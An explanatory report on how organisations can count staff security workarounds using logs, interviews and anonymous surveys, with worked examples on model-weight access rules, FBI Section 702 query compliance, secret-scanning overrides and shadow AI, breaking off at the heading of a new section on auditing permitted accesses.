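# Measuring security workarounds through telemetry, interviews and anonymous surveys

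## What security workarounds are and why they are hard to count

A security workaround is a way of getting work done that avoids a control or departs from a security rule, without intent to harm. A control is a technical or procedural measure meant to protect a system or its data, such as a password, a lock on the server room or a requirement that two people approve the copying of a file. Workarounds occur in all kinds of workplaces. Office staff write passwords on paper and email documents to colleagues who are still waiting for access. Sasse's slides on why people avoid security measures, *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, list gadgets that jiggle a computer mouse so that the screen never locks. Jim Blythe, Ross Koppel and Sean Smith argued in *Circumvention of Security* (2013) that good people routinely break security rules while trying to do their jobs, contrary to the textbook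 view that only bad people do.

Employers have practical reasons to count workarounds. A rule that half the staff avoid gives much less protection than it appears to. Widespread rule-breaking also makes the signs of an attack hard to pick out, as Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) point out in *Learning from “Shadow Security”*, a study of 118 interviews at a multinational.

Intent separates a workaround from sabotage. A payroll clerk who borrows a colleague's login to get the month's wages out on time is using a workaround, while an administrator who borrows the same login to wipe the payroll database out of spite is committing sabotage. If the clerk picks the wrong name from the address list and sends the wage file to a stranger, that is a mistake, because she didn't mean to send it there. A less clear case is a clerk who emails the file home to finish it over the weekend, unaware that the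 rules forbid this. It counts as a workaround because she deliberately did something that breaks a rule, but she would sincerely deny ever having used one.

An approved exception is a legitimate departure from a rule, one that someone with authority over that rule has permitted and recorded. If a manager tells a new recruit to use somebody else's login "for now", this is still a workaround if nobody recorded the permission or the manager had no authority over that rule.

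Evidence about workarounds comes in two broad forms, telemetry and self-report. Telemetry is the automatic record of activity on computers and networks, such as who logged in, which file they opened and how much data they sent outside the organisation. Self-report is what people say about their own behaviour in an interview, diary or survey. Telemetry seldom shows why someone did something. The clerk's borrowed login and the saboteur's produce the same entry, and the records differ only once the saboteur deletes the database.

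### Why well-meaning staff break security rules

For most employees, security is a side task that competes with the work their managers judge them on. In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large commercial organisations about why they did or did not comply with security policies. Their reasons concerned the burdens and benefits of complying, both for themselves and, as they saw it, for the organisation. The researchers proposed that each person has a limited amount of effort to give to security, which they called a compliance budget. Every forced password change and every wait for a permission uses up some of it. People comply until the effort demanded of them exceeds this budget, then look for a workaround.

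How employees use up this budget matters as much as its size. According to Sasse, the burden they perceive matters more than the burden a manager could measure, and it accumulates from one task to the next. She includes mental and physical effort, as well as the delay, failure or restarting of the work that the control interrupted. Employees weigh this burden against the risk of sanctions and of damage to the organisation, taking into account how likely each seems. In one of her examples, a worker spends 30 minutes a day logging in and two hours a month updating passwords, which adds up to about a day and a half of work every month. If the burden does accumulate, the control that people avoid may be a small demand that happened to come last, rather than the one that wore them out.

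Some people give up the work instead of working around the security rules. Sasse mentions employees who stop answering email from home or decline a company laptop. They break no rule, so anyone counting violations would record their behavior as a success.

Seventeen interviews can support this kind of explanation, but not an estimate of how many people reach their limit. The budget also has no unit, so nobody can calculate in advance where an employee's limit lies. *“Comply or Die” Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013), a larger study that drew on 126 interviews at an energy company and 1,256 survey responses, also found that employees prioritised their main task. Half of the employees in the interview analysis had shared passwords to get colleagues into systems quickly, and 53% had used personal, unencrypted USB drives to share data they thought sensitive.

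Kirlappos and colleagues sorted the reasons for non-compliance into three groups. Complying often took too much time or effort. Changing someone's permissions, for example, took about a week, and employees with deadlines could not wait that long. Other employees did not know the rule or the danger behind it. They believed, for instance, that deleting the files from a USB drive made it safe to lose, although anyone who finds the drive can easily recover them. In the remaining cases, employees could not comply even if they wanted to, because the network drive was full or the encrypted USB drives that the company issued were too small for the files. Password rules could also belong in this group. University College London's *Human-centred security policy*, which describes this research's influence, reports Sasse's calculation that following Britain's old password guidance was equivalent to memorising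 a new 600-digit number every month.

The causes call for different remedies and affect a count differently. People who do not know a rule cannot report breaking it, while those who found it too slow know they broke it but may prefer not to say so. People who could not comply are probably more willing to talk because they can blame the equipment, as the interviewees at the energy company did.

The survey at the same company shows how easily a figure can be mistaken for a count of workarounds. In one scenario, a team had to share a large set of files before a deadline, but some members lacked permission to open them. The most popular response, chosen by 32.6%, was to email the restricted archive to the whole group, which those who chose it rated a serious breach, at 4 out of 5. But the researchers had offered only four courses of action, and all four broke the rules. The figure therefore shows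 which violation people found most tempting, not that a third of the staff would commit one or had done so.

### Model weights and the people who need them

Security workarounds and the difficulty of counting them matter a good deal for companies that develop AI, because these companies hold model weights. Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how an AI model behaves, and anyone who copies them has the model. A weight-access rule sets out who may read, copy or move model weights, from where, and for what purpose.

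RAND, an American research organisation, made the case for such rules in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Training a leading model takes enormous amounts of computing, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights avoids that expense and can run the model for a fraction of a cent per thousand words, without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. If the model is capable enough to matter for national security, the harm may reach well beyond the company.

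Staff use the weights all the time, so the weights cannot be locked away entirely. Researchers load them to test a model, train it further or trace a fault. RAND observes that most of these uses do not require free access to read the full weights, and recommends software interfaces that let people work with a model but make copying difficult. Its experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Delay is part of that dispute, since added layers of security can slow the development of AI, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

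With frequent access, urgent work and controls that take time, a lab's staff should use up their compliance budget quickly. This is an inference, since the interviews behind the idea of a compliance budget took place in other kinds of business. A later RAND report contrasts weights, which a lab can keep on central, secured servers, with research ideas, which spread through documents and conversation. A lab that keeps its weights this way can log each read, which makes access to them easier to measure.

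### Why the count is hard

The people who know about a workaround are mostly those who use it, their colleagues and their managers, and each has a reason to keep quiet. Users risk a reprimand and the loss of the shortcut. Colleagues benefit from the same favours; those who shared passwords at the energy company expected others to do the same for them. Managers want the work finished, and some at that company described borrowed logins as normal practice for anyone new to a project. Harsh penalties further discourage people from speaking openly. Kirlappos and colleagues mention a company that publicly declared any breach of its principal security rules to be grounds for instant dismissal, so employees who admitted a breach would have been confessing to a sackable offence. If the company had enforced this policy, it would have had to dismiss half its workforce every month.

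A lack of complaints can mislead the security team, because a rule that everybody quietly avoids produces as few complaints as one that everybody follows. Kirlappos and colleagues warn in their work on shadow security that organisations may take this silence as proof that all is well. Some of their interviewees had raised problems and felt that nobody listened, which can discourage further complaints while leaving the problems unsolved.

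Telemetry alone cannot reliably count workarounds, because many of them look like ordinary work. When one employee logs in with another's password, the system records a valid login by the password's owner. When a researcher who has permission to read a weight file reads it for a purpose the rule excludes, the system records a permitted read.

Investigators therefore rely on several methods. Logs, the most familiar kind of telemetry, record actions as they happen, usually with the account and time but not the reason. Interviews reach fewer people but can uncover their reasons, as well as unexpected workarounds. Surveys can cover a whole workforce with the same questions and be used to estimate the share of staff who use workarounds, if enough people respond and do so truthfully.

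### Five quantities

At an invented lab, 120 staff are allowed to read model weights in one quarter, and the lab's systems log 50,000 reads. Fifty of those reads, made by 24 people, break a weight-access rule. A real lab would not know these last two figures, which are the ones it is trying to find.

Prevalence is the share of people who used a workaround at least once in a stated period. Here it is 24 out of 120, or 20%. The event rate is the share of recorded actions that broke a rule, which here is 50 out of 50,000, or 0.1%. Both describe the same quarter, but a director who heard only one would get a very different impression from a director who heard only the other. One can also change without the other. If a single researcher had made all 50 reads, the event rate would still be 0.1%, but prevalence would drop below 1%, and the lab would need to talk to one person rather than write a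 new rule.

The other quantities describe how well a method of detection works. Suppose the lab runs software over its logs to flag suspicious reads, with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Complied | 500 | 49,450 | 49,950 |
| Total | 540 | 49,460 | 50,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real workarounds that a method detects, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of compliant cases that it correctly leaves unflagged, here 49,450 out of 49,950, or 99%. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are real workarounds, is only 40 out of 540, or about 7%. The software wrongly flags just 1% of compliant reads, but these outnumber workarounds by 999 to 1, so it produces 500 false alarms and only 40 correct flags. A lab that reported all 540 flags as violations would overstate the problem more than tenfold.

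Self-report also has a sensitivity, which is the share of people who used a workaround and admit it. If all 120 staff answered a survey, and half of the 24 who had used a workaround denied it, the survey would detect 12 of them and put prevalence at 10% instead of the true 20%. The result would be the same if only 12 people had used a workaround and all of them admitted it.

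## Turning access rules into events that can be counted

The invented lab's event rate was easy to calculate because someone had already decided what counted as a read and what counted as breaking a rule. Real rules are seldom defined that clearly. RAND's list of security controls for model weights, for example, sensibly includes restricting access to authorised personnel, but two auditors could examine the same logs and disagree about how often staff had ignored this rule. They might disagree about whether to count a researcher who changed teams in January and kept her access until March.

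To count breaches of a rule, a lab has to rewrite the rule as an act that an outsider could recognise in a record. The lab also has to choose a period, a population and a denominator, which is the total it divides the number of breaches by. "Use approved machines only" might become "a read of a file in the weight store, between 1 January and 31 March, by a machine that was not on the approved list when the read began". The population would then be the 120 staff allowed to read weights, and the denominator would be the 50,000 reads they made that quarter.

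Even "read" needs a definition. Developers often split a large model across many files, so loading it once can produce hundreds of log entries. If one person loads a large model on the wrong machine, the lab could record hundreds of breaches by counting log entries, but only one by counting loads.

### Five rules and the traces they leave

The table restates five plausible rules for access to model weights as acts. The evidence a breach leaves depends on what the lab records, and searching those records is a separate task.

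| Rule | Act to count | Trace of a breach | Breach that may leave no trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved machines only | A read by a machine that is not on the approved list at the time | The machine's identifier in the read log | Someone operates an approved machine remotely from an unapproved one |
| No copies outside the store | Saving all or part of a weight file anywhere else | A large transfer, or a file elsewhere with the same contents | Someone loads weights for permitted work, then saves them to a disk that nobody monitors |
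| No shared credentials | Use of an account by anyone but its owner | One account active in two places at once | A colleague uses the owner's unlocked computer |
| A second person's approval | A read without a valid approval, recorded beforehand, from someone else | A read with no matching approval | Someone borrows a colleague's login and approves their own request |
| A stated purpose | A read with no written purpose, or for a different purpose from the one written | An empty field in the request form | Someone writes an acceptable purpose and does something else |

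The rule on purpose covers two events: leaving the purpose field empty and entering a false purpose. Software can count empty fields, but finding a false purpose requires checking what the person did afterwards. A lab that counts only empty fields should report them as "reads with no stated purpose" rather than "reads for an improper purpose", because it hasn't checked what the reads were for. The approval rule has a similar gap, since an approver who agrees to every request without looking at it satisfies the definition in the table but defeats the point of the rule.

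The FBI must follow comparable rules when it searches intercepted communications. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each one. With a few exceptions, FBI staff who want to search this material for information about an American need a foreign intelligence purpose, a lawyer's prior approval and a written reason. *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, reports that department lawyers checked about 9,089 such searches over one year and found that 127 broke the rules. The lawyers sorted these violations by which condition had failed. Forty-nine searches lacked a lawyer's approval, and another 68 failed the legal standard for the search itself, 37 of them only because someone had mistyped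 a search term.

Those 37 searches were mistakes, so they were breaches but not workarounds. A lab would have some accidental breaches too. It can count all breaches first, then remove any that turn out to be accidental before describing the rest as workarounds. In the worked example, all 50 reads were deliberate.

### Exceptions, unclear cases and unforeseen acts

An approved exception is still a read, so it belongs in the denominator, but it doesn't count as a breach. To qualify, the permission must be given before the act, cover that person and that act, and still be in force. FBI approvals last at most 180 days, and the reviewers counted two searches as breaches because staff had relied on expired approvals. A workaround doesn't become an exception if a manager approves it afterwards. The lab should publish the number of exceptions next to the number of breaches, since it could otherwise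 reduce the breaches to zero by approving every request.

Other cases are unclear because the rule itself is unclear. For example, a technician might replace a broken approved machine with an identical one and give it the old name. The rule's author may never have considered whether the approval covers the replacement. Lawyers at the FBI and the Justice Department often disagreed over even the basic definitions in FISA, the US surveillance law, according to *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI, DOJ on Key FISA Processes* (2022), an article by the US privacy group EPIC. Poor communication between them also delayed reports to the court that oversees FISA searches when breaches occurred.

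A lab can ask two people to classify each unclear case separately, without knowing whose read it was, and have the rule's owner settle any disagreement. Until the unclear cases are settled, the lab can report a range. With 50 clear breaches and ten unresolved reads, the event rate lies between 0.10% and 0.12%. Leaving the classification to the people whose work is under review would be unwise. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review of research in hospitals, mentions a study of nurses who avoided having to report errors by redefining what an error was.

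Hospitals also provide an example of an act that a system's designers did not foresee. Many require nurses to scan a barcode on the patient's wristband before giving medicine, to confirm that they have the right patient. *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* describes research that listed 15 types of workaround, including some nurses' practice of attaching patients' barcodes to computer carts. A nurse could then scan the right barcode at the wrong bedside, and the record would not show the error.

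A system can also fail to record acts that nobody foresaw. The FBI's main search system had a filter that let staff pick out the people in contact with a surveillance target and read their messages. Nobody had classed using this filter as a search, so the system did not record it or require approval. Justice Department lawyers learned of the filter in about August 2024 and concluded that using it was a search under the rules. They had no historical data for checking past uses, though they thought most would probably have met the legal standard.

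When a lab finds a workaround, it can ask whether the act defeats the purpose of the rule. The University of Groningen's *Digital workarounds* distinguishes complying with a technology from complying with the organisation's policy, and argues that bypassing the technology can be beneficial if it respects the policy's intent. For example, a researcher who avoids a faulty request form by getting the same approval in a signed email has bypassed a control without weakening it much. The lab should still count this as a workaround, but record it separately from a read that nobody approved.

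### Improvisation and non-compliance

A Swedish survey supports keeping such cases apart. Woltjer (2017), in *Workarounds and trade-offs in information security*, analysed answers from a nationwide sample of 156 white-collar workers. He distinguished improvisation, in which people devise their own way of handling conflicting goals or gaps in the procedures, from non-compliance. People who saw more conflict between security and other goals used both kinds of workaround more often, with a correlation of 0.351 for improvisation and 0.536 for non-compliance.

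Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one answer that goes along with variation in the other. That share is about 12% for improvisation and 29% for non-compliance, so most of the differences between people remain unexplained. With 156 respondents, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 0.2 to 0.5 for the first correlation and 0.4 to 0.6 for the second. Both relationships are probably real, at least in what people report, but their strength is uncertain.

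The correlations do not show that conflict causes workarounds. It may well do so, and the interviews behind the compliance budget also suggest that it does, but people who have broken a rule also have a reason to describe it as an obstacle to their work. The correlations also do not measure how many people used a workaround. They could be the same in a company where almost everyone uses one every day and in a company where a few people use one once a year.

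Woltjer also found that people with more security knowledge improvised more often, with a correlation of 0.257. If this holds in an AI lab, where many staff are highly technical, a count of rule violations alone could miss much of the improvisation by its most knowledgeable people. Some of their improvisations may be safer than the official procedure, and others may create weaknesses no rule covers yet.

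### Choosing the denominator

The invented lab's prevalence of 20% is more useful than its event rate of 0.1% for deciding whether to change a rule. When a fifth of the staff have broken a rule, the rule or the tools for following it probably need attention, and reprimanding 24 people is unlikely to help for long. The event rate is better for planning checks and for comparing a busy quarter with a quiet one. At 0.1%, an auditor who picked 1,000 reads at random would expect to find only one breach.

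Neither figure measures harm. One copy of the weights on a stolen laptop could expose the model, while 49 reads with an empty purpose field might do no harm. In their *Measurement Guide for Information Security*, written for the US standards agency NIST, Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri (2024) caution that a single measure may not provide enough data for decisions about risk.

Prevalence also depends on the length of the period. If the same 24 people break the rules every quarter, prevalence over the year is 20%. If a different 24 people do so each quarter, it is 80%. The lab cannot convert a quarterly figure into an annual one without knowing how much the quarterly groups overlap.

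Each rule may need its own denominator. Credential sharing happens through logins, so the lab should divide by logins rather than reads. If only 1,000 of the 50,000 reads required a second person's approval and 20 of them lacked it, staff broke that rule 2% of the time, which the overall rate of 0.1% doesn't show. The rules can also overlap, since one read may lack both an approval and a purpose. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* observed nurses in four Dutch hospitals and counted each administration of medicine once, even if it involved several workarounds. If a lab counts overlapping reads the same way, its totals for the separate rules will add up to more than its overall total.

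Two percentages with similar names can have different denominators. *Evaluation of Security Training and Awareness Programs* (Jayatilaka, Beu and colleagues, 2021) lists two common measures from tests in which a company sends its own staff fake phishing emails. The click rate is the share of all employees who click on a link. The re-click rate covers only those who clicked the first time and then received another test. If 10% click and half of them click again, the re-click rate is 50%, although only 5% of the staff fell for both emails.

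A denominator can also leave out the cases that matter most. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a US government fact sheet, gives a compliance rate of 98.9% for FBI searches about Americans, but this covers only the searches that the FBI had identified as such. If an agent wrongly labels a search as about a foreigner, the calculation omits that search. When reviewers examined 10,667 searches with the foreign label, they found 64 that were about Americans. An AI lab would make the same error if it calculated compliance with its approval rule only from the reads for which staff had requested approval.

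Counting breaches per person can also show whether a few people account for many of them. The same 10,667 searches included 149 breaches of various kinds, and one employee accounted for 43. Without those 43 searches, the event rate would drop from 1.4% to 1.0%.

### Why the definition has to come first

The lab should write down its definitions before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a manager who learns that the 24 people include the lab's best researchers may decide that some of their reads were not breaches, and a security team hoping for a bigger budget might be tempted to count more reads as breaches. Both could do this without being dishonest, because there are reasonable arguments for counting an unclear case either way.

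The choice of definition can change a study's conclusion. Karlsson, Karlsson and Åström (2017), in *Measuring employees’ compliance*, sent a survey to 600 white-collar workers and measured compliance in two ways, one based on security alone and one that also accounted for competing demands from the organisation. Conflicts between security and other demands were unrelated to compliance on the first measure but explained a great deal of it on the second. A researcher who chose a measure after seeing both results could have supported either view.

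A new rule can create breaches even if nobody changes what they do. Of the 49 FBI searches made without a lawyer's approval, 23 took place in the first two months after approval was required. A new exception has the opposite effect. The employee with 43 breaches had been searching for junk messages, which broke the rules because it had no intelligence purpose. In September 2024 a court approved an exception for searches that only find and mark junk, so later counts would have excluded the same activity.

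Changes to a system can cause similar confusion. Transparency reports collected by the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies (ODNI, 2025) show that FBI searches about Americans fell by 94%, from 3,394,053 in the year to November 2021 to 204,090 in the following year. In mid-2021 the FBI had stopped its system from including Section 702 material in searches by default, so staff who had been searching it unknowingly no longer did, whether or not their habits had changed. The earlier year also included about 1.9 million searches from a single investigation into cyberattacks.

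At about the same time, the FBI stopped counting repeated searches for the same term, which reduced its 2022 total from 204,090 to 119,383. *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, a Just Security article by critics of the searches, reports the fall from around 200,000 to 57,094 in 2023 and notes that the counting method changed in between. The drop is 72% if the old method is used for 2022 and the new one for 2023, but 52% if the new method is used for both years.

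The FBI's count rose from 5,518 to 7,413 in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). That year the FBI also changed the contact filter so that the system would record its use as a search. Some of this increase, too, could therefore be existing behaviour that the FBI had not previously counted.

When ODNI changed its counting method, it recalculated the two previous years and published both sets of figures. A lab can do the same if it still has the original records. If it is replacing its logging system, it can run the old and new systems together for a quarter. Suppose the old system had been recording about 30 breaches a quarter and the new one records 45. If the old system still records about 30 during the overlap, the extra 15 probably come from better logging.

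## Detecting workarounds with logs and discovery tools

Once a lab has decided what counts as a breach, it has to find records that show breaches. Companies keep most of these records for other reasons, such as tracing faults or counting software licences, so the detail an investigator needs may be missing. Discovery tools, which search telemetry for applications, devices or accounts that the organisation has not approved, have the same limitation.

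### What each source records

Storage access logs are the most direct evidence of access to model weights. An entry usually records the account, the file, the time, the machine and whether someone read, changed or deleted the file. If it also records the amount of data sent, an analyst can distinguish a person who checked a file's metadata from one who copied the whole file. But the log doesn't show what happens to the weights after they reach another machine.

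Sign-in records show when someone logged in to an account, from which device and roughly where, and whether they passed a second check, such as a code sent to a phone. An account active in London and Toronto within the same hour suggests that two people share it. But a remote-access service can produce the same pattern by routing one person's traffic through another country.

An inventory of staff computers lists the programs installed on each machine, while monitoring software records which programs ran, what they started and what they connected to. Inventories are simpler but miss software that was never formally installed. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) presents a tool for finding unapproved AI agents on Windows computers. An AI agent uses a language model to choose actions, such as running a command, which other programs carry out. A working agent can be a script of a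 few dozen lines, which would not appear in an inventory.

Network records show which machine contacted which address, when, and how much data it sent. Domain-name records add the name of the service, because a computer has to look up a website's numerical address before connecting. Encryption normally hides what the person sent. Canale and Soulis list other gaps: network records do not show which program opened a connection, and they omit laptops outside the company's network and AI models that run on a laptop, which produce no outside traffic.

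Cloud-application discovery compares these records with a catalogue of online services and lists those that staff use without approval. Its results depend on the catalogue. Canale and Soulis's tool uses a similar list, with entries for 39 AI tools and 184 addresses of AI services. It missed agents that reached a model through an unlisted intermediary.

Data-loss prevention tools examine the content of emails, uploads and file transfers, then record, warn about or block anything that matches a pattern, such as a bank account number or source code. Such a tool might catch the payroll clerk who emails the wage file home. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual analysis of security incidents, uses a similar case to illustrate breaches that employees commit for convenience. Convenience was the motive in 60% of the breaches it classes as misuse of access by insiders.

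Finally, some controls let people override them after typing a reason. The resulting record is unusual because it includes both the override and the person's explanation at the time.

### From a log entry to a confirmed case

Suppose the invented lab wants to find reads by machines not on its approved list. At 21:40 on 12 February, a researcher's account reads a large weight file from a workstation. The storage system logs the read, often as many separate entries. Software copies these to a central database, converts the times to one time zone and groups the entries from the same read.

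A rule then compares the workstation's identifier with the approved list as it stood at 21:40 that evening, because the lab may have added or removed machines since. The workstation is not on the list, so the software raises an alert and attaches the log entry, that version of the list and the account's sign-in record.

So far the lab knows only that the records do not match. An analyst checks whether anyone approved an exception, then asks the equipment team whether the workstation is a replacement for an approved one. If neither explains the read, and nothing suggests theft, the analyst asks the researcher. Suppose she says the approved machines were all busy and she used a spare one to finish a test before a deadline. The analyst then records a confirmed workaround.

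The lab should keep separate totals for alerts, reviewed alerts and confirmed cases. Suppose it has 525 alerts but time to review only 200. If the analysts choose those 200 at random and confirm 10, the lab can estimate that about 26 of the 525 are genuine. If they start with the alerts that look worst, they will probably confirm more, but the lab can't apply that rate to the rest.

### Why most alerts are false

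The detector in the first worked example caught 80% of the rule-breaking reads. Suppose the lab has a weaker one, which catches half of the 50 rule-breaking reads and wrongly flags 1% of the other 49,950. It would produce 25 true alerts and about 500 false ones, a precision of just under 5%. Reviewing all 525 alerts at 15 minutes each would take about 131 hours, more than three working weeks.

Catching more breaches would barely improve precision. A detector that caught all 50 but still flagged 1% of compliant reads would have a precision of only 9%. The lab has to reduce false alarms. For half of the alerts to be genuine, a detector that catches 25 breaches could wrongly flag only 0.05% of compliant reads, or 25 reads.

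One way to do this is to add context. Suppose 300 of the 500 false alerts concern reads with an approved exception or machines that the equipment team had replaced. If the software checks the exception and replacement records before it raises an alert, it avoids those 300 without losing any true alerts. Another way is to narrow the rule, for example by flagging only large transfers to unapproved machines. The table shows possible results of these changes, with invented numbers for the narrow rule.

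| Detector | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | Breaches missed | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad rule | 25 | 500 | 5% | 25 | 131 hours |
| Broad rule with added context | 25 | 200 | 11% | 25 | 56 hours |
| Narrow rule | 15 | 30 | 33% | 35 | 11 hours |

The narrow rule would suit a security team that wants to investigate the most dangerous copying quickly. It is worse for counting workarounds, since it misses 35 of the 50 breaches. Even the broad rule finds only half of them, so the 25 confirmed cases are a minimum. The lab could double that number to estimate the total if it knew the detector's sensitivity was 50%. To measure sensitivity, it could stage harmless breaches, with permission, and see how many the detector flags. This would probably give too high a figure, because the security team would stage the kinds of breach it had already thought of.

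Jayatilaka and colleagues recommend signal detection theory for judging how well employees recognise phishing emails, and it is useful for software too. It measures separately how well a person or program can tell threats from harmless cases and how readily they raise an alarm. Lowering a detector's threshold only makes it raise alarms more readily, so it catches more breaches but also produces more false alarms. Adding relevant context can help it tell threats from harmless cases more accurately.

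Canale and Soulis tested this with 12 AI agents, three other AI components and nine harmless programs, running each five times on one workstation. They compared their tool with two rules based only on behaviour. One rule flagged any program that kept an outgoing connection open and ran commands on the computer. Ordinary programs that download and install software do this as well as agents, so the researchers gave some agents a "twin" that ran the same script but connected to a service unrelated to AI.

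Both behavioural rules flagged every twin. Canale and Soulis's own tool flagged none, because it also checked which service the program had contacted. It still detected every agent in most of the runs. This is good evidence that behaviour alone was not enough to separate these programs. The result is a poor guide to the precision a company could expect, because half the programs in the test were agents, whereas nearly all programs on a real workstation are harmless. False alarms would also annoy people who had done nothing wrong, because the tool makes suspected users acknowledge a notice.

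### What people do when they can override a warning

Secret scanning shows more clearly how staff respond to an imperfect detector. A secret is a password or key that lets a program log in to another system, and anyone who can read shared code can read the secrets stored in it. In *Why secret detection tools are not enough*, Rahman, Imtiaz and colleagues (2022) studied a software company whose scanner checked code as developers submitted it and blocked anything that looked like a new secret. Developers could remove the suspected secret, abandon the submission or override the block.

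In the year to May 2020, the company's developers overrode 51.4% of roughly 142,000 warnings. The telemetry recorded the file, the user, the time and the action the developer took, but it did not show whether the suspected secret was real. The researchers therefore sent an anonymous survey to 451 developers who had overridden a warning in the previous seven days, with a link to the code to help them remember. They made it anonymous because some people in the trial surveys had worried about being blamed. The 113 who replied gave these answers:

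| Developer's account of the overridden warning | Replies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It was not a real secret | 50 | 44% |
| It was real, and they had already removed it | 16 | 14% |
| It was real, and they intended to remove it | 9 | 8% |
| It was real, and they would leave it there | 16 | 14% |
| It was already in the code before their change | 7 | 6% |
| Another answer, in their own words | 15 | 13% |

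The override rate is therefore a poor measure of workarounds. Only 41 of the 113 developers (36%) reported that the secret was real. If that share held for every override, developers would have stored a real secret after about 19% of all warnings, compared with an override rate of 51%. This estimate is shaky because three-quarters of the developers did not reply, and nobody checked the answers of those who did. "It was a false alarm" is also the easiest answer to give, even in an anonymous survey.

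The developers' reasons resemble those in other research on workarounds. Most who planned to leave a secret in place said it did not belong to a live product or protected nothing important. Rahman and colleagues warn that an intruder can use an unimportant system to reach a more valuable one. Of the nine who planned to remove the secret later, some did not know what to use instead, and others had a deadline or found removal too difficult.

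The telemetry also suggests that complying took more work than overriding. Developers who removed a suspected secret made an average of 6.6 attempts to submit their code, compared with 2.6 for those who used a one-time override, though a few extreme cases, some with hundreds of attempts, raise these averages. Overrides were also concentrated, with a fifth of the developers who received warnings accounting for 85% of the suspected secrets that entered the code. These developers may have been careless, or may have worked on the files that set off the scanner most often. The company ran further scans on stored code, so it could still catch a real secret after an override.

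Asking people for a reason when they override a control would avoid relying on their memory, but they can learn to give whatever answer is accepted without further questions. *Who is the IT Department Anyway* (Van Acken, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) studied the Dutch branch of a professional services company with more than 5,000 employees. Staff could install software from outside the company's app store if they typed a justification. One interviewee said the reason was always to support a client project. This may well have been true, but it did not explain why the approved software was inadequate.

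A lab could instead offer a short list of reasons, including "the approved tool is too slow" and "I think this warning is wrong", with space for a comment. Reports of wrong warnings would help the lab find faulty rules. The answers would still be named self-reports, so people who expected a reprimand would have good reason to choose the safest one.

### Unapproved AI tools in company telemetry

Unapproved use of AI tools, or shadow AI, is a useful test of these methods because many companies now try to measure it. Verizon's report draws on data from almost a hundred contributors, and its main set of incidents runs from November 2024 to October 2025. It found that 67% of users reached AI services from company devices through non-company accounts, down from 72% a year earlier. The share of employees who regularly used AI on company devices, defined as at least once every 15 days, rose from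 15% to 45%.

The 45% includes people whose employers had approved the tools they used, although Verizon's own press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), gives the same figure for unapproved "shadow AI" in its summary. The 67% describes the kind of account people used, which did not necessarily break any rules, since some employers may allow personal accounts. Unauthorised AI browser extensions are a clearer sign of rule-breaking, and more than 15% of users at the average company had them. These extensions often collect the contents of the pages users visit, which could include internal company sites.

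Data-loss prevention records add some evidence about what staff share. Shadow AI was the third most common non-malicious action by insiders in Verizon's 2025 data, and its share of events had quadrupled from the previous year. In a breakdown of 858,440 events, source code was the type of data people most often sent to AI tools. Research and technical documents appeared in 3.2% of policy violations. Verizon notes that a small group often commits many of an organisation's policy violations, so part of the fourfold rise may come from a few people who upload files repeatedly. Part may also come from companies that have only just started monitoring AI websites.

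Other figures have different denominators. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor's measurements of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had installed at least one MCP server, a program that gives AI agents access to tools or data. The 50.8% includes approved servers as well as some that were missing from the companies' central inventories. Akamai, which sells security products, reported in 2026 that nearly half of enterprise AI use bypasses corporate security, which can't be compared directly with Verizon's 67% of users.

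These figures show that personal accounts and unauthorised extensions are common where companies have looked for them. They do not give the prevalence of unapproved AI use across all employers, because companies that contribute telemetry have already chosen to monitor their staff and may differ from those that have not.

### What telemetry misses

Telemetry mostly covers equipment that the employer controls. One employee whom van Acken and colleagues interviewed said people used their phones when the company blocked a website they needed. Others worked on a client's laptop or through a client's accounts, where any records would belong to the client. AI features inside approved software also reduce what an organisation can see and audit, according to *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on critical infrastructure. A network record might show only a connection to an approved service.

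Storage logs do not record photographs or speech. People are unlikely to copy model weights by either means, because a large model consists of billions of numbers, but they can break the rules that protect the weights by photographing a page of confidential settings or telling a colleague a password. A manager can also approve a researcher's access aloud. The log will then show that she read the files without a recorded approval, but not that she believed she had permission.

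Shared accounts distort prevalence. Suppose 10 of the invented lab's 24 rule-breakers had used one team account. The log would show violations under 15 accounts, and the lab would calculate a prevalence of 12.5% instead of 20%. The event rate would still be correct, since the log would contain all 50 reads.

Records also expire. If the lab deletes its storage logs after 30 days and counts breaches at the end of the quarter, it can search only the last third of the period. If the breaches were spread evenly, about 17 of the 50 would still be in the logs. Dividing 17 by all 50,000 reads would give an event rate of 0.03%, when the true rate is 0.1%. Canale and Soulis's tool identified certain AI services from a list of recent domain-name lookups, which kept each name for only one to five minutes. When an agent ran intermittently, the tool detected it in about one scan in three.

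Keeping logs longer would not reveal why someone made a permitted read of model weights or used an outside tool. The Dutch company prohibited outside tools for business tasks but implicitly allowed them for private ones. Its monitoring could detect that an employee had used a tool, but not whether the task was private or business. If the company had counted every use as a breach, it would have included permitted private use, and it would have missed the actual breaches by ignoring all use. In an anonymous survey, employees could at least report which kind of task they had used each tool for.

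## Auditing whether permitted accesses were justified

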